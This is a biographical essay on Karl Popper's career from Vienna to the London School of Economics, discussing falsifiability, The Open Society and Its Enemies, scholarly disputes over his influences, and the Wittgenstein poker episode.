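# Karl Popper's career: from Vienna to the London School of Economics

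## Vienna, 1902–1936: the doctorate and Logik der Forschung

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher of science and politics. He is best known for proposing that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it, and for *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a defence of democracy against totalitarian thought. He took his doctorate at the University of Vienna in 1928 and taught in a secondary school there from 1930. From 1937 he lectured in philosophy at Canterbury University College in Christchurch, New Zealand. He moved to the London School of Economics in 1946, became professor of logic and scientific method in 1949 and retired in 1969, but kept writing into the 1990s.

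### Training

Popper grew up in a wealthy household with about 10,000 books. His father was a lawyer. Both parents had converted from Judaism to Lutheranism, but other Viennese still regarded Popper as a Jew. War and inflation ended the family's security. At sixteen he left school and enrolled at the university, where he tried many subjects and stayed with mathematics and theoretical physics.

In the spring of 1919 Popper became a communist for two or three months. Shortly before his seventeenth birthday he saw the Vienna police fire on unarmed young socialists who were trying to free some arrested communists. Several died. In his British Academy memoir *Karl Raimund Popper*, Watkins (1997) judged that the shooting turned him against Marxism more than against the police. Popper (1974) explained this reaction in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*. Marxists wanted to intensify the class struggle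 because they held that capitalism caused more deaths than the revolution would, and he had accepted this calculation without asking whether any science could support it.

In the same period, Popper also did unpaid work in the child guidance clinics of Alfred Adler, a psychologist who traced much of human conduct to feelings of inferiority. He heard Albert Einstein lecture on relativity too, and was dazed until a fellow student, Max Elstein, explained the theory to him. In May 1919 two British expeditions had observed a solar eclipse and found that starlight bends near the sun, as Einstein had predicted. Popper was most impressed by Einstein's remark that general relativity would be untenable if a certain shift in spectral lines did not exist. He had never heard a Marxist or a follower of Adler name a condition that would make their own theory untenable.

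From 1922 to 1924 Popper was apprenticed to a cabinetmaker, Adalbert Pösch, and feared that his preoccupation with the theory of knowledge had harmed his work on an order of thirty mahogany desks. After a year of social work with neglected children, he entered the Pedagogic Institute, which the City of Vienna founded in 1925 to support school reform. Its students also took university courses, through which he met Karl Bühler, the professor of psychology. He qualified as a secondary teacher of mathematics and physical science in 1929. The next year he found a post and married Josefine Henninger, a fellow student, who later taught herself to type so that she could prepare his manuscripts.

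### The dissertation and the dispute over Otto Selz

Bühler belonged to the Würzburg school, a group of experimental psychologists who studied thinking. An earlier generation had explained thinking by association, in which ideas that occur together become linked and one calls up the next. By the 1920s competing schools had broken that consensus, and Bühler spoke of a "crisis in psychology", asking whether it was still one science and what method it should use. In *Krise der Psychologie*, Bühler (1927) used a comparison to show what the associationists had missed: the signs for adding and multiplying in a complex arithmetical expression matter as much as the digits, and a craftsman's technique matters as much as the material.

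Popper had planned a study of human memory with an introduction on method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the introduction grew until it replaced the study. The question of method was Bühler's own, and he directed the change of topic. The result was "Zur Methodenfrage der Denkpsychologie" ("On the Problem of Method in the Psychology of Thinking"). It argued against Moritz Schlick, one of Popper's examiners, who hoped to make psychology scientific by turning it into a science of brain processes. Schlick led the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists known for logical positivism.

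Popper thought this ideal was misconceived. Sturm (2012), in *Bühler and Popper*, reads the dissertation as an attempt to extend a Kantian strategy of Bühler's to the psychology of thinking. Kant approached a disputed field by asking what makes knowledge in it possible, and on that approach Schlick's plan seems to start in the wrong place. To take Bühler's example of arithmetic again, a researcher looking for the brain process behind an addition must already know from psychology what distinguishes adding from multiplying.

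Popper later called the thesis a "hasty last minute affair" and never looked at it again, but it gave him a way out of psychology. He had concluded that the associationists were repeating an old mistake in logic. Aristotle's logic deals with sentences such as "Men are mortal", in which a copula joins two terms, and the associationists had turned this into two ideas joined in the mind. Since a mistake in logic could lead to bad psychology, he thought logic had to come first. A lesser reason for leaving psychology, he said, was that Otto Selz, another psychologist of the Würzburg school, had anticipated some of his results.

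Scholars still dispute how much Popper owed to Selz. In Popper's mature account of learning, an organism begins with an expectation, tries solutions when the expectation fails, and discards those that do not work. He called this the searchlight theory, because expectations determine where one looks, and contrasted it with a "bucket theory" in which the mind simply fills up with sense impressions. Ter Hark (2003), in *Searching for the Searchlight Theory*, argued that Popper borrowed the idea from Selz and that its earliest traces are in the dissertation.

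Ter Hark (2004), in *Popper, Otto Selz, and the Rise of Evolutionary Epistemology*, also challenged Popper's dates. Popper said that he had argued against Hume's account of habit in a 1927 thesis for the Pedagogic Institute. Ter Hark found that the thesis was about habit in education. Its preface describes its method as essentially inductive, and Popper never wrote the theoretical section he had promised. In his dissertation a year later, Popper still treated induction as the path to knowledge. No manuscript documents the solution to the demarcation problem that he dated to 1919. The philosopher of science John Norton has similar suspicions. He wrote "Creating the creation myth of a great discovery" beside Popper's later lecture on the discovery and asked why it mentioned dates so often.

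In *Between Selz and Popper*, Erneling (2010) accepts that Otto Selz played a part in Popper's development but finds no convincing evidence that he inspired the idea of bold conjectures, the part most important to the philosophy of science. In *The Roles that Otto Selz and Karl Popper Played in 20th-Century Psychology*, Wettersten details Popper's debt to Selz's psychology but holds that Selz's philosophy of science conflicted with both Popper's early and late views, so Popper cannot have been restating it. In *De Karl Bühler à Karl R. Popper*, Toccafondi (1999) gives more of the credit to Bühler and quotes Popper as saying that Bühler had influenced him far more than any member of the Vienna Circle.

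Ter Hark's argument about dates seems stronger than his charge that Popper borrowed from Selz. It rests on manuscripts, and their editor, Hansen (2018), holds in *Karl Poppers „Frühe Schriften“ und „Die beiden Grundprobleme der Erkenntnistheorie“* that only surviving writings can show how the ideas arose. Popper conceded that he put the pieces together only after the doctorate. The charge of borrowing needs more support than it has so far, because Selz described how people solve problems, and no such description yields a rule for deciding which theories are scientific.

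### From two problems to one book

Popper did not consider writing a book until 1929 or 1930, when Herbert Feigl, a member of the Vienna Circle, talked with him all night and told him to write one. By early 1932 he had finished the first volume of *Die beiden Grundprobleme der Erkenntnistheorie* ("The Two Fundamental Problems of the Theory of Knowledge"). Schlick, Rudolf Carnap, Otto Neurath and others in the Circle read the typescript. Schlick and Philipp Frank accepted the work for their series, but the publisher, Springer, would print no more than 240 pages. Popper shortened it, but Springer returned that version too, and Popper's uncle Walter Schiff finally cut about half the text. The result appeared late in 1934 as *Logik der Forschung*. The longer work was not published until 1979.

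Popper's two problems were demarcation, or what separates empirical science from everything else, and induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones or to a general law. The usual answer to the first was that scientists use induction, generalising from observations, while astrologers and metaphysicians do not. In the Vienna Circle's newer version, a statement has meaning only if observation can verify it, so metaphysics is nonsense. Popper objected that metaphysical ideas have often been forerunners of scientific ones. He also saw little difference between verification and induction, and thought induction indefensible.

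Popper followed David Hume on induction. However many white swans someone has seen, it does not follow that the next will be white. Adding a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones does not help if the principle itself rests on experience, because the argument is then circular. Kant had tried to justify such a principle independently of experience. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the 1959 English edition of *Logik der Forschung*, Popper called the attempt ingenious but unsuccessful. He also rejected the weaker claim that induction makes theories probable, though not certain.

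His own answer starts from an asymmetry. Take a law of the form "every A is B". No finite number of As that are B entails the law, while a single A that is not B entails that the law is false. More generally, suppose that a theory T and some auxiliary assumptions H together entail a prediction p:

(T and H) → p

If p turns out false, it follows that T and H are not both true. This inference, *modus tollens*, is purely deductive. If p turns out true, nothing follows about the truth of T. Scientists can therefore learn from experience without induction if they propose theories first and then try to refute them. The method works only on theories that some possible observation would contradict. Popper called this property falsifiability and made it his criterion of demarcation, so he answered the questions of induction and demarcation with one idea. He never meant falsifiability as a test of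 meaning, though readers often took it for one.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) distinguished sharply between conceiving an idea and examining it logically. How people arrive at their theories did not matter to his account, and he left that question to psychologists.

The eclipse of 1919 illustrates the criterion. From general relativity, together with assumptions about telescopes and star positions, physicists deduced that stars near the darkened sun would appear displaced by a definite amount. Newtonian physics made this displacement very improbable, and failure to observe it would have counted against Einstein. For contrast, Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. In ter Hark's account of the example, a Freudian says that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved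 sublimation, while an Adlerian finds feelings of inferiority in both. If a theory fits either act equally well, neither act can be evidence for it. The example is effective against loose explanations of single cases after the event, but it does not prove that no psychoanalyst could state a version of the theory that rules something out.

Marxism was a different case for Popper. Marx had made genuine predictions, which events refuted, and his followers then reinterpreted the theory to fit.

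### Decisions, objections and degrees

Popper held that a scientific theory is refuted by a "basic statement", a report that a thing of a certain kind exists at a certain place and time. For example, the law of conservation of energy amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine. The statement "there is a perpetual motion machine in region k" contradicts the law and would, if true, falsify it.

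But someone may doubt the report, and the statements used to check it can be doubted in turn. Popper accepted this, holding that perceptions may cause a scientist to accept a basic statement but only other statements can justify it. Scientists therefore have to decide where to stop testing. He compared this decision to a jury's verdict. Jurors follow rules of procedure and agree on a statement of fact, but their agreement does not make it true, and a later court may quash the verdict. He also compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp, where the builders stop once the piles are firm enough to carry the structure for the time being.

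Popper held that a single true counter-instance logically refutes a law, but he agreed that in practice one contrary report is never enough. Instruments fail, observers make mistakes, and a scientist can always blame an auxiliary hypothesis and keep the theory. Scientists often do keep theories despite contrary evidence, and sometimes they are right to. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers saved Newton's theory by supposing an unknown outer planet, and they found Neptune. Popper's rule allows such rescues when the added hypothesis is itself testable, so that the whole system rules out more than it did before. It forbids rescues that make the system rule out less, such as denying that a black swan is a swan.

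The reply is a good one, but its drawback is that whether a theory counts as scientific now depends on how its defenders treat it as well as on its logical form. Popper acknowledged that falsifiability is not a very sharp criterion, and Imre Lakatos pressed the point in London decades later.

Testability also comes in degrees, and Popper used this to explain simplicity. He said that scientists prefer simple hypotheses because they are easier to refute if false, not because they are more likely to be true. Two points fix a straight line, so a third observation can refute the claim that a path is straight. Three points fix a circle and five an ellipse, so a fourth observation can refute the claim that an orbit is circular, but refuting the less specific claim that it is an ellipse takes a sixth. The mathematician Karl Menger had suggested that Popper use dimension theory for such comparisons.

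It follows that good theories are improbable. The more content a theory has, the more ways it can be wrong, just as "A and B" can never be more probable than "A" alone. Popper used the word "corroboration" for the standing of a theory that has survived severe tests. Only theories with a great deal of content can be highly corroborated, so corroboration cannot be a probability. It describes a theory's past performance and does not predict its future performance. Even so, Popper thought it rational to act on the best-corroborated theory available.

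Popper's solution to the problem of induction looks weakest when someone has to choose a theory to act on. An engineer who picks the theory with the better record wants some reason to expect that record to continue, and Hume had said nobody could supply one. Popper answered that there is no better idea of rationality than openness to criticism. That may be true, but it doesn't give the engineer a reason to expect the record to continue.

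Popper himself saw another difficulty and gave the book's longest chapter to it. Physicists rely on statements of probability, but strictly speaking no observation contradicts such a statement, since even a fair coin may come up heads a thousand times in a row. He again turned to method, arguing that scientists must adopt rules against evading refutations and must treat even an accepted refutation as a conjecture.

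### Reception, England and the choice of Christchurch

The book was reviewed in several languages and received more reviews than the English edition did twenty-five years later. Carnap and Carl Hempel praised it. Neurath called Popper the Circle's "official opposition", and Hans Reichenbach, who defended inductive probabilities, wrote a harsh review, to which Carnap replied. Popper had never belonged to the Circle. Schlick chose the members of its Thursday seminar and did not invite him, though Popper read papers to several of the groups around it. But the book had appeared in the Circle's own series, and many philosophers abroad took him for a positivist who had merely replaced verifiability with falsifiability.

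Einstein wrote to Popper about *Logik der Forschung* in 1935. Biographers disagree about how Einstein got the book. Munz (1998), in *Popper, Karl Raimund*, says that he read it in manuscript. Watkins, drawing on research in the Einstein papers, reports that Frieda Busch sent him a copy in April 1935, some months after publication. Her son-in-law, the pianist Rudolf Serkin, was a friend of Popper's, and she explained in her covering letter that the author was a Jew in Vienna with no prospects there. Watkins's account is much better documented. Einstein told Popper that the book had pleased him "very much in many respects". He approved of falsifiability as the decisive feature of scientific theories, pointed out some mistakes and offered to help make the work known. Popper replied deferentially and at length, but defended the points on which he thought he had been right.

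Busch was right about Popper's prospects. Antisemitism had closed university teaching to him, and most of his colleagues at the school where he taught were covert Nazis. In 1935 the philosopher Susan Stebbing invited him to lecture at Bedford College, London. He took unpaid leave while his wife went on teaching, and spent about nine months in England over two visits.

At Bedford College, Popper spoke about Alfred Tarski instead of himself. Tarski, a Polish logician, had explained his theory of truth to Popper in a Vienna park earlier that year. The old idea that a true statement corresponds to the facts had failed because it was unclear what that correspondence could be. Tarski distinguished the language under discussion from a metalanguage, in which one can speak both of that language's sentences and of the things they are about. In the metalanguage one can say that the German sentence "Schnee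 ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, which removes the mystery from correspondence. Tarski's exact methods applied only to formalised languages, but Popper thought they were enough to make the idea of truth respectable again. *Logik der Forschung* had used that idea without analysing it, since to call a theory falsified is to call it false.

At a meeting of the Aristotelian Society in 1936, after Bertrand Russell read a paper on the limits of empiricism, Popper told the audience in halting English that he did not believe in induction at all. They took it for a joke and laughed.

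Two acquaintances from these months later mattered greatly to Popper. Friedrich Hayek, a Viennese economist at the London School of Economics, had him read an early paper on historicism to his seminar. The art historian Ernst Gombrich, whom Popper had met only briefly in Vienna, also lived in a bedsitter in Paddington, and the two met often.

The visits did not lead to a post. Then the biologist Joseph Woodger showed Popper an advertisement from Christchurch for a professorship and a lectureship, and he applied for both. Late in 1936, back in Vienna, he had two offers. Cambridge offered a year of academic hospitality at £150, an arrangement meant for refugees. Christchurch offered the lectureship, which was permanent and started at £400. He and his wife would have preferred Cambridge, but someone else could take that place, so he asked for it to go to Friedrich Waismann of the Vienna Circle,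 who got it. The Poppers resigned from their schools and left Vienna within a month.

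## Christchurch, 1937–1945: teaching and The Open Society

### The post and the quarrel with Sutherland

Popper arrived in Christchurch in March 1937, at the start of the academic year. He was the only philosopher at Canterbury University College and taught the whole subject, from introductory courses to logic, ethics and the history of philosophy. He also gave courses for scientists and took classes for the Workers' Educational Association, which taught adults outside the universities. He called the library conditions "hopeless". Carnap, Hempel and other friends in America paid for his subscription to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. He later recalled that someone at the college told him any time he spent on research was stolen from the hours it paid him to teach.

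Popper's pay became a grievance, whose history Watkins reconstructed in *Karl Raimund Popper*. The advertisement had offered £400 rising to £500, without making clear whether these were English or New Zealand pounds. They were New Zealand pounds, but the college paid him the equivalent of £400 sterling, which was NZ £500 and the top of the lecturer's scale. It promoted him to senior lecturer from January 1941, but put him at the bottom of the new scale, also £500, and his pay stayed there until he left. In March 1945 he complained to Gombrich that everyone else on the staff had received at least four rises. He had started higher than he might have expected, but with a heavy mortgage and an insurance policy to protect his wife, the Poppers came to feel very poor.

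Popper's head of department was Ivan Sutherland, an anthropologist who specialised in Māori affairs. The college council appointed both men at the same meeting, according to *New Professors Appointed*, a newspaper report of December 1936. Sutherland got the chair of philosophy, which Popper had also applied for.

Popper made two documented complaints. In 1940 he told the rector, Dr Hight, that Sutherland was spreading a charge that he was disloyal to the British cause. There was talk that he had gone to a refugee's party to celebrate the fall of Holland. Hight replied that he was convinced of Popper's absolute loyalty. In 1944 Popper asked for an official investigation, adding that a change in examiners' fees had cost him most of his share although he still did all the examining in philosophy. There was a new rector by then, and apparently nothing happened.

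Popper also alleged that Sutherland had sworn to drive him out of New Zealand and had denounced him to the police. The second charge remains unproven, and Watkins, who was generally on Popper's side, doubted it. Popper was technically an enemy alien, so the police would have interviewed him anyway, and Sutherland may only have taken the chance to cast doubt on him when they asked. Munz put more of the blame for the hostility on Popper, who regarded Sutherland as an academic nonentity, resented ranking below him and mistook ordinary university bureaucracy for an attempt to stifle him.

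Popper was nonetheless a very successful teacher. He lectured without notes, slowly and in a heavy accent, and seemed to be thinking aloud. According to Munz, by the early 1940s he was the most talked-about member of the staff, and students and colleagues were arguing about his defence of science against critics who saw it as a threat to the imagination. The geologist R. S. Allan and the chemist H. N. Parton befriended him, and the physiologist John Eccles invited him to lecture at the University of Otago.

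In July 1945 these four, with the mathematician H. G. Forder and the chemist J. Packer, issued a pamphlet called *Research and the University*. The Greymouth Evening Star printed an extract under the title *Research Specialists* (1945). The signatories said that New Zealand had lost distinguished European scholars because it believed it could not afford to keep them, and argued that the country could not do without such people. They wanted specialists to teach their specialities and thought the university greatly overvalued examinations. Popper's own case fitted the complaint. He told Gombrich that when friends protested about his salary, they were told that he was too good for the place and that nobody would try to hold him. By the time the pamphlet appeared, he had a post in London.

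### From an article to a book

In his first year Popper gave a seminar paper, "What Is Dialectic?", against thinkers who welcome contradictions as a source of new ideas. He argued that contradictions lead to new ideas only as long as people try to get rid of them. He then began turning the talk he had given at Hayek's seminar into an article, "The Poverty of Historicism". A short section dealt with essentialism, the doctrine that science should discover the hidden nature of things, and briefly mentioned Plato. This section kept growing until it became the first volume of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*.

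Popper said he made his final decision to write *The Open Society* in March 1938, on the day he heard that Germany had invaded Austria. He set up an organisation in New Zealand to help refugees. He later counted sixteen relatives who died in the Holocaust.

Popper had been writing about Marx in German since 1935, but he wrote the volume on Plato in English from the start, with Fowler's *Modern English Usage* beside him. Margaret Dalziel helped with the drafts. Colin Simkin, a young economist, discussed the problems with him for nearly four years and introduced him to Keynes's ideas. The college did not let him use departmental paper for research, so he bought his own, and his wife typed and retyped his handwritten drafts.

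### The argument

Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its future. In "The Poverty of Historicism" he argued that historicists confuse laws with trends. A law holds without exception, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. For example, a country may grow richer for two centuries until an epidemic ends the growth. Astronomers can predict far ahead because the solar system, unlike any society, is isolated and repeats its motions.

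Popper also gave a shorter argument. What people know affects history, and nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow, since predicting it would mean already knowing it. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history. This is a good argument against forecasting anything that depends on new knowledge. But a historicist may reply that some outcomes, such as the collapse of capitalism, will happen whatever people discover. To answer that, Popper has to rely on the difference between laws and trends.

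He thought the belief was harmful as well as false, because people who are told that totalitarianism is inevitable may stop resisting it. He had watched this happen in Austria, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marxists in effect welcomed fascism as a necessary step towards the end of capitalism.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper (1945) traced historicism back to Greece. He called a society closed if its people live by tribal customs that they treat as magical and beyond question, and open if they may criticise their institutions and have to take responsibility for their own decisions. He placed the first open society in Athens in the fifth century BC and argued that many Athenians found its freedom hard to bear. On his reading, Plato offered them a way back to the closed society. Plato held that the things we see are decaying copies of perfect Forms,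 and that cities decay too, passing through oligarchy and democracy to tyranny. Popper read the *Republic* as a plan to stop this decay through fixed classes, censorship, useful lies and rule by philosophers. Justice in such a city, Popper wrote, meant only the health and stability of the whole. He compared this with the claims that modern totalitarians made for a race or a class.

Classicists accused Popper of bad translation and of missing Plato's irony. They disputed, for example, his reading of the passage on philosopher kings, in which he took Plato to be demanding the forcible suppression of people who pursue only politics or only philosophy. The Victorian editor James Adam had taken Plato to mean that such people should not be allowed to pursue one without the other, which Popper said idealised Plato. William Gorton, in *Karl Popper: Political Philosophy*, accepts that the critics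 exposed errors in Popper's scholarship but holds that later writers on Plato could not avoid his argument. Popper's points about censorship and fixed classes do not depend on disputed translations, but his account of Plato's motives is much more speculative.

After Plato, the book discusses Aristotle, Hegel and Marx. Aristotle thought that a thing's essence shows itself as the thing develops, and Popper saw this as the origin of the idea that a nation has a destiny that only its history can reveal. Hegel described history as a conflict of ideas through which reason unfolds. Marx replaced ideas with economic systems and predicted that capitalism would end in revolution, followed by communism.

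Popper was far gentler with Marx than with Plato. He accepted Marx's picture of unrestrained capitalism as unjust and inhumane, but attacked his prophecy of revolution. For instance, Marx had explained low wages by a surplus of workers. Popper asked why capitalists did not compete for workers and drive wages up, if employing them was so profitable. He suggested that the exploitation Marx observed came from low productivity and imperfect competition. If so, reform might cure it, and revolution was not inevitable.

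Popper was also gentle toward the Soviet Union. The National Interest's *Popper's Return Engagement* quotes him crediting Stalin with "bold and often successful experiments in social engineering". Gorton says Popper at first thought totalitarianism existed only on the right. This is hard to reconcile with Munz's recollection that Popper was well known in Christchurch for exposing communism as totalitarian. Popper was more critical of the Soviet Union in later editions of *The Open Society*.

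Popper proposed piecemeal social engineering, in which a government changes one institution at a time, watches the results and corrects its mistakes. He contrasted this with utopian engineering, which tries to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. No one can foresee all the effects of a change, and when planners change everything at once, they cannot tell which measure caused which effect. They also need great power to carry out the plan, and by silencing people who complain, they lose information that would reveal their mistakes. Popper said in a note that piecemeal reform could be bold and need not keep to small problems, provided that reformers took on no more complexity than their experience had prepared them for. This answers the objection that some evils are too large for small repairs, but it also makes the two methods harder to distinguish.

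He applied the same thinking to democracy. He replaced the question political philosophers had asked since Plato, who should rule, with the question of how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought democracy was the best answer because voters can dismiss a government without bloodshed. This defence does not require the majority to be wise or even well informed, just as his account of science does not require anyone to prove a theory true. Voters only have to recognise a failure and have the means to act on it. Popper gave little thought to how those means should be designed, beyond insisting that other powers must balance those of the rulers.

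### Suffering and happiness

Piecemeal reformers still have to decide which problems come first, and Popper addressed this in two of the book's notes. A note to the fifth chapter lists three principles: tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant, the recognition that all moral urgency comes from suffering, and the fight against tyranny. Under the second, Popper proposed replacing the greatest happiness of the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He called this one of the fundamental principles of public policy, "admittedly not the only one". A note to the ninth chapter gives his reasons. Someone who is suffering appeals directly for help, but someone already doing well makes no such appeal to be made happier. Utilitarians also treat pain as negative pleasure, and Popper objected that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", least of all one person's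 pain by another's pleasure. He feared that governments trying to maximise happiness would become benevolent dictatorships. He also compared reducing suffering to the task of science as he saw it, which is to eliminate false theories.

The philosopher R. N. Smart named this view in his 1958 paper *Negative Utilitarianism*, which attacked it. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and the view would make it the ruler's duty. Smart thought this plainly wicked. He added that, by the same reasoning, a painless murder benefits the victim. Knutsson points out that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published the argument about destruction in 1955, as an objection to a theory of his own.

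Smart admitted that the example does not quite work against Popper, who had two other principles and could call the ruler intolerant or tyrannical. But he thought both principles were justified by the misery that intolerance and tyranny cause in the long run, and there would be no long run after the explosion. Popper's wording gives Smart some support, since Popper describes the fight against tyranny as a way to safeguard the other principles. But Popper also says that laws must safeguard them, not the benevolence of people in power, and Smart's ruler has nothing to recommend him except benevolence. Smart's brother J. J. C. Smart (1989) concluded that Popper, read charitably, is not a negative utilitarian in this sense.

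That seems right. Popper was offering guidance for public policy, and he never said that reducing suffering overrides everything else. But he did not say how to rank his principles when they conflict. If no pleasure can outweigh any pain, the happiness that the ruler would destroy still doesn't count against using the weapon. Popper escapes the objection only because he had other principles.

### The search for a publisher

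Watkins dates the book's completion to October 1942, though Popper went on revising it into 1943. Popper thought a rejection from overseas might delay him by a year, so he needed someone abroad to offer the book to publishers. He tried America first because paper was scarcer in Britain. In *Unended Quest* he complained that his friends in America did nothing for months and then consulted a famous authority, who found the book too irreverent towards Aristotle.

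Watkins showed that the friends had some excuse. Popper wanted to send the typescript to Alfred Braunthal but had the wrong address, so he sent it without warning to Frederick Dorian, an acquaintance from Vienna who had no interest in it. Dorian brought in another friend, Fritz Hellin. When Popper finally reached Braunthal, Braunthal read the book with delight, and he and Hellin passed it to Carl Friedrich, professor of government at Harvard. If Friedrich had liked it, he might have persuaded Harvard University Press to publish it. At about the same time, G. E. Moore rejected "The Poverty of Historicism" for the journal *Mind*.

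In April 1943 Popper turned to publishers in England and asked Gombrich to take over the search. Gombrich passed a copy of the manuscript to Hayek, who began reading it in July and was deeply impressed. Cambridge University Press and several other publishers refused the book because of its length and its treatment of Plato. Hayek then tried Routledge, which was publishing his own *The Road to Serfdom*, and Herbert Read accepted it there. Gombrich oversaw the book's production and received as many as 95 airletters of corrections. Popper had considered calling it "A Social Philosophy for Everyman" and "Three False Prophets". The title in the contract was "The Open Society and its Antagonists". Popper cabled "Consider Enemies Better", which led the postmistress to inform the police. The book came out in November 1945.

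### The London readership

Hayek had been looking for a way to bring Popper to the London School of Economics. Abraham Wolf, who held its part-time chair in logic and scientific method, had retired in 1941, and Hayek wanted the school to replace the chair with a full-time readership, a senior post just below professor. To do so, he had to persuade his colleagues, above all the sociologist Morris Ginsberg, that Popper was interested in the social sciences. The typescript of The Open Society gave him the evidence he needed. He showed it to the director, Alexander Carr-Saunders, who liked it. The political theorist Harold Laski, who was already reading it for another publisher, was enthusiastic. In November 1943 the appointments committee authorised Hayek to ask Popper whether he would apply.

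The board made its decision in the spring of 1945. Of the nine applicants, it took only Popper and Casimir Lewy seriously. Ginsberg was wavering. He had liked the chapter on sociology in *The Open Society*, but "The Poverty of Historicism", which Hayek had also sent him and was publishing in his journal *Economica*, seems to have made him uneasy about its implications for his own subject. He also saw signs of arrogance in Popper. The internal expert, H. F. Hallett, was opposed. Hayek had meant to attend, but the board postponed its meeting and he could not give up his place in a wartime convoy to America.

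The outcome therefore depended on the two external experts, Sir David Ross and L. J. Russell. Hayek had created the opening and supplied the evidence, but he could not control the vote. Ross, an Aristotelian scholar, might have been expected to react as Friedrich had, but both he and Russell strongly supported Popper.

In March 1945 the University of Sydney voted by a small majority to appoint Popper to a lectureship. According to the newspaper report *Lecturer In Philosophy*, the main objection was that he was an unnaturalised Austrian. He also turned down a chair at Otago. Hayek's cable from London, addressed "c/o Bus from Hermitage", reached him on the way back from a holiday at Mount Cook. The Poppers sailed from Auckland at the end of November.

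### Popper's politics

Whether the Popper of *The Open Society* belonged to the left is still in dispute. His biographer Malachi Hacohen wants to reclaim him for the left. Hacohen (1996), in *Karl Popper in Exile*, connected the book with the progressives of Vienna around 1900, many of them assimilated Jews who wanted a society in which nationality and descent would not matter. Hacohen (2018), in *Karl Popper, the open society, and the cosmopolitan democratic empire*, called him "a non-Marxist socialist". Much in the book supports this. Popper wrote that the state must protect the economically weak from the economically strong, and that the principle of leaving the economy alone must be abandoned.

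Caldwell (2005), in *Recovering Popper*, praised Hacohen's reconstruction of how Popper's ideas developed, but argued that Hacohen's wish to make Popper useful to the left had led him to neglect and distort parts of the story, particularly Popper's relationship with Hayek. In March 1944 Popper told Hayek that he had learnt more from him than from any other living thinker, except perhaps Tarski. Hayek disliked the phrase "social engineering", which suggested to him a planner imposing a design on an economy. Popper kept the phrase, but under Hayek's influence he came to insist that the state should intervene through clear general rules rather than by giving officials wide discretion.

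Hayek first read the typescript in July 1943, after Popper had finished it. Popper cited Hayek's earlier papers against central planning in a note, but later added to that note that many of Hayek's leading ideas had been unknown to him when he wrote it. Hacohen's view of the book as Popper first wrote it is therefore well supported. Caldwell's objection is stronger for the years that followed, though Hacohen himself concedes that Popper lost his commitment to reform after the war and grew more sympathetic to libertarianism. *Hacohen on Popper*, Rafe Champion's review of the biography, goes further and argues that Popper's principles lead to a minimal state, but Champion has to correct Popper's views on monopoly and unemployment to reach that conclusion. Popper himself did not go that far. As late as 1974, according to the Hoover Institution, which holds his papers, he still thought that the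 state should take a controlling interest in public companies.

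## The London School of Economics, 1946–1969

### The new reader and the meeting with Wittgenstein

Popper reached England in January 1946 to take up the readership that Hayek had worked to create. *The Open Society* had come out two months earlier, and people were already talking about it. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave it a glowing review. Bertrand Russell probably left his complimentary copy unread until Popper asked him to recommend the book to an American publisher. Russell then praised it strongly and said in a public lecture that Popper had "brilliantly advocated" the case against Plato.

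Ravetz (1995), in *Karl Popper, 1902-1994*, thought the book succeeded largely because of its timing, despite its amateur history. The war had made Marxism respectable again in Britain, but by the late 1940s Stalin's conduct was driving away people who had tried to work with communists. Popper gave them a coherent account of what was wrong with Marxism. His admirers included politicians of the moderate left and right, such as Anthony Crosland and Edward Boyle. Watkins, in *Karl Raimund Popper*, judged that the book lost its urgency in the West by the later 1950s because its ideas had largely won.

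On 25 October 1946 Popper spoke to the Moral Science Club in Cambridge. Its chairman was Ludwig Wittgenstein, a Viennese philosopher who had strongly influenced the Vienna Circle. Wittgenstein thought that philosophers had only puzzles to clear up, not genuine problems to solve. Russell was there too. According to Trainer's *Hot-Tempered Philosophy*, it is the only known occasion when the three men were together.

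Watkins reconstructed the evening from several accounts. The club's invitation had asked for a short paper stating "some philosophical puzzle", and Popper began by expressing astonishment at the wording. Wittgenstein took this as a complaint against the secretary and defended him. Popper then raised what he considered real problems. Wittgenstein dismissed induction as a merely logical problem and the existence of actual infinities as a mathematical one. Popper turned to the validity of moral rules. Wittgenstein, who had been waving a poker about, demanded an example of a moral rule, and Popper replied, "Not to threaten visiting lecturers with pokers". People laughed, and Wittgenstein stormed out, telling Popper that he was confusing the issues. Russell called after Wittgenstein that it was he who was causing the confusion.

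The witnesses disagree about much of this. In his autobiography, Popper got the title of his own talk wrong and left out Russell's remark. Munz attributed to Russell words that Watkins thought Popper must have spoken. Hiram McLendon, an American student of Russell's, remembered Wittgenstein calming down and staying. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dueling philosophers*, David Edmonds and John Eidinow's investigation of the evening in their book *Wittgenstein's Poker* casts serious doubt on Popper's version, and the evidence does not show that Wittgenstein left in a fury because he had lost the argument. The Spectator (2001) called Popper's version self-aggrandising. Most witnesses said Wittgenstein left early, but his reasons remain uncertain.

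Neither Popper nor Wittgenstein persuaded the other. Three weeks later Wittgenstein gave the club a talk on the method of philosophy, recorded in the minutes as a reply to Popper. Popper returned to the subject when he became chairman of the Philosophy of Science Group in 1951, arguing that genuine philosophical problems are rooted in science. His argument answers Wittgenstein's objection quite well, since a problem can belong to logic or mathematics and still be real.

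### The professorship

Popper soon wanted a chair. A London professor earned nearly twice as much as a reader, but Popper's courses were optional for students at the School, which made a chair in philosophy hard to justify. In 1948 he turned down an approach from Vienna. He also considered applying for the Cambridge chair that Wittgenstein had given up, and asked the biologist Peter Medawar whether anything in his manner stood in his way. Medawar apparently told him about people he had hurt by being tactless, and Popper did not apply.

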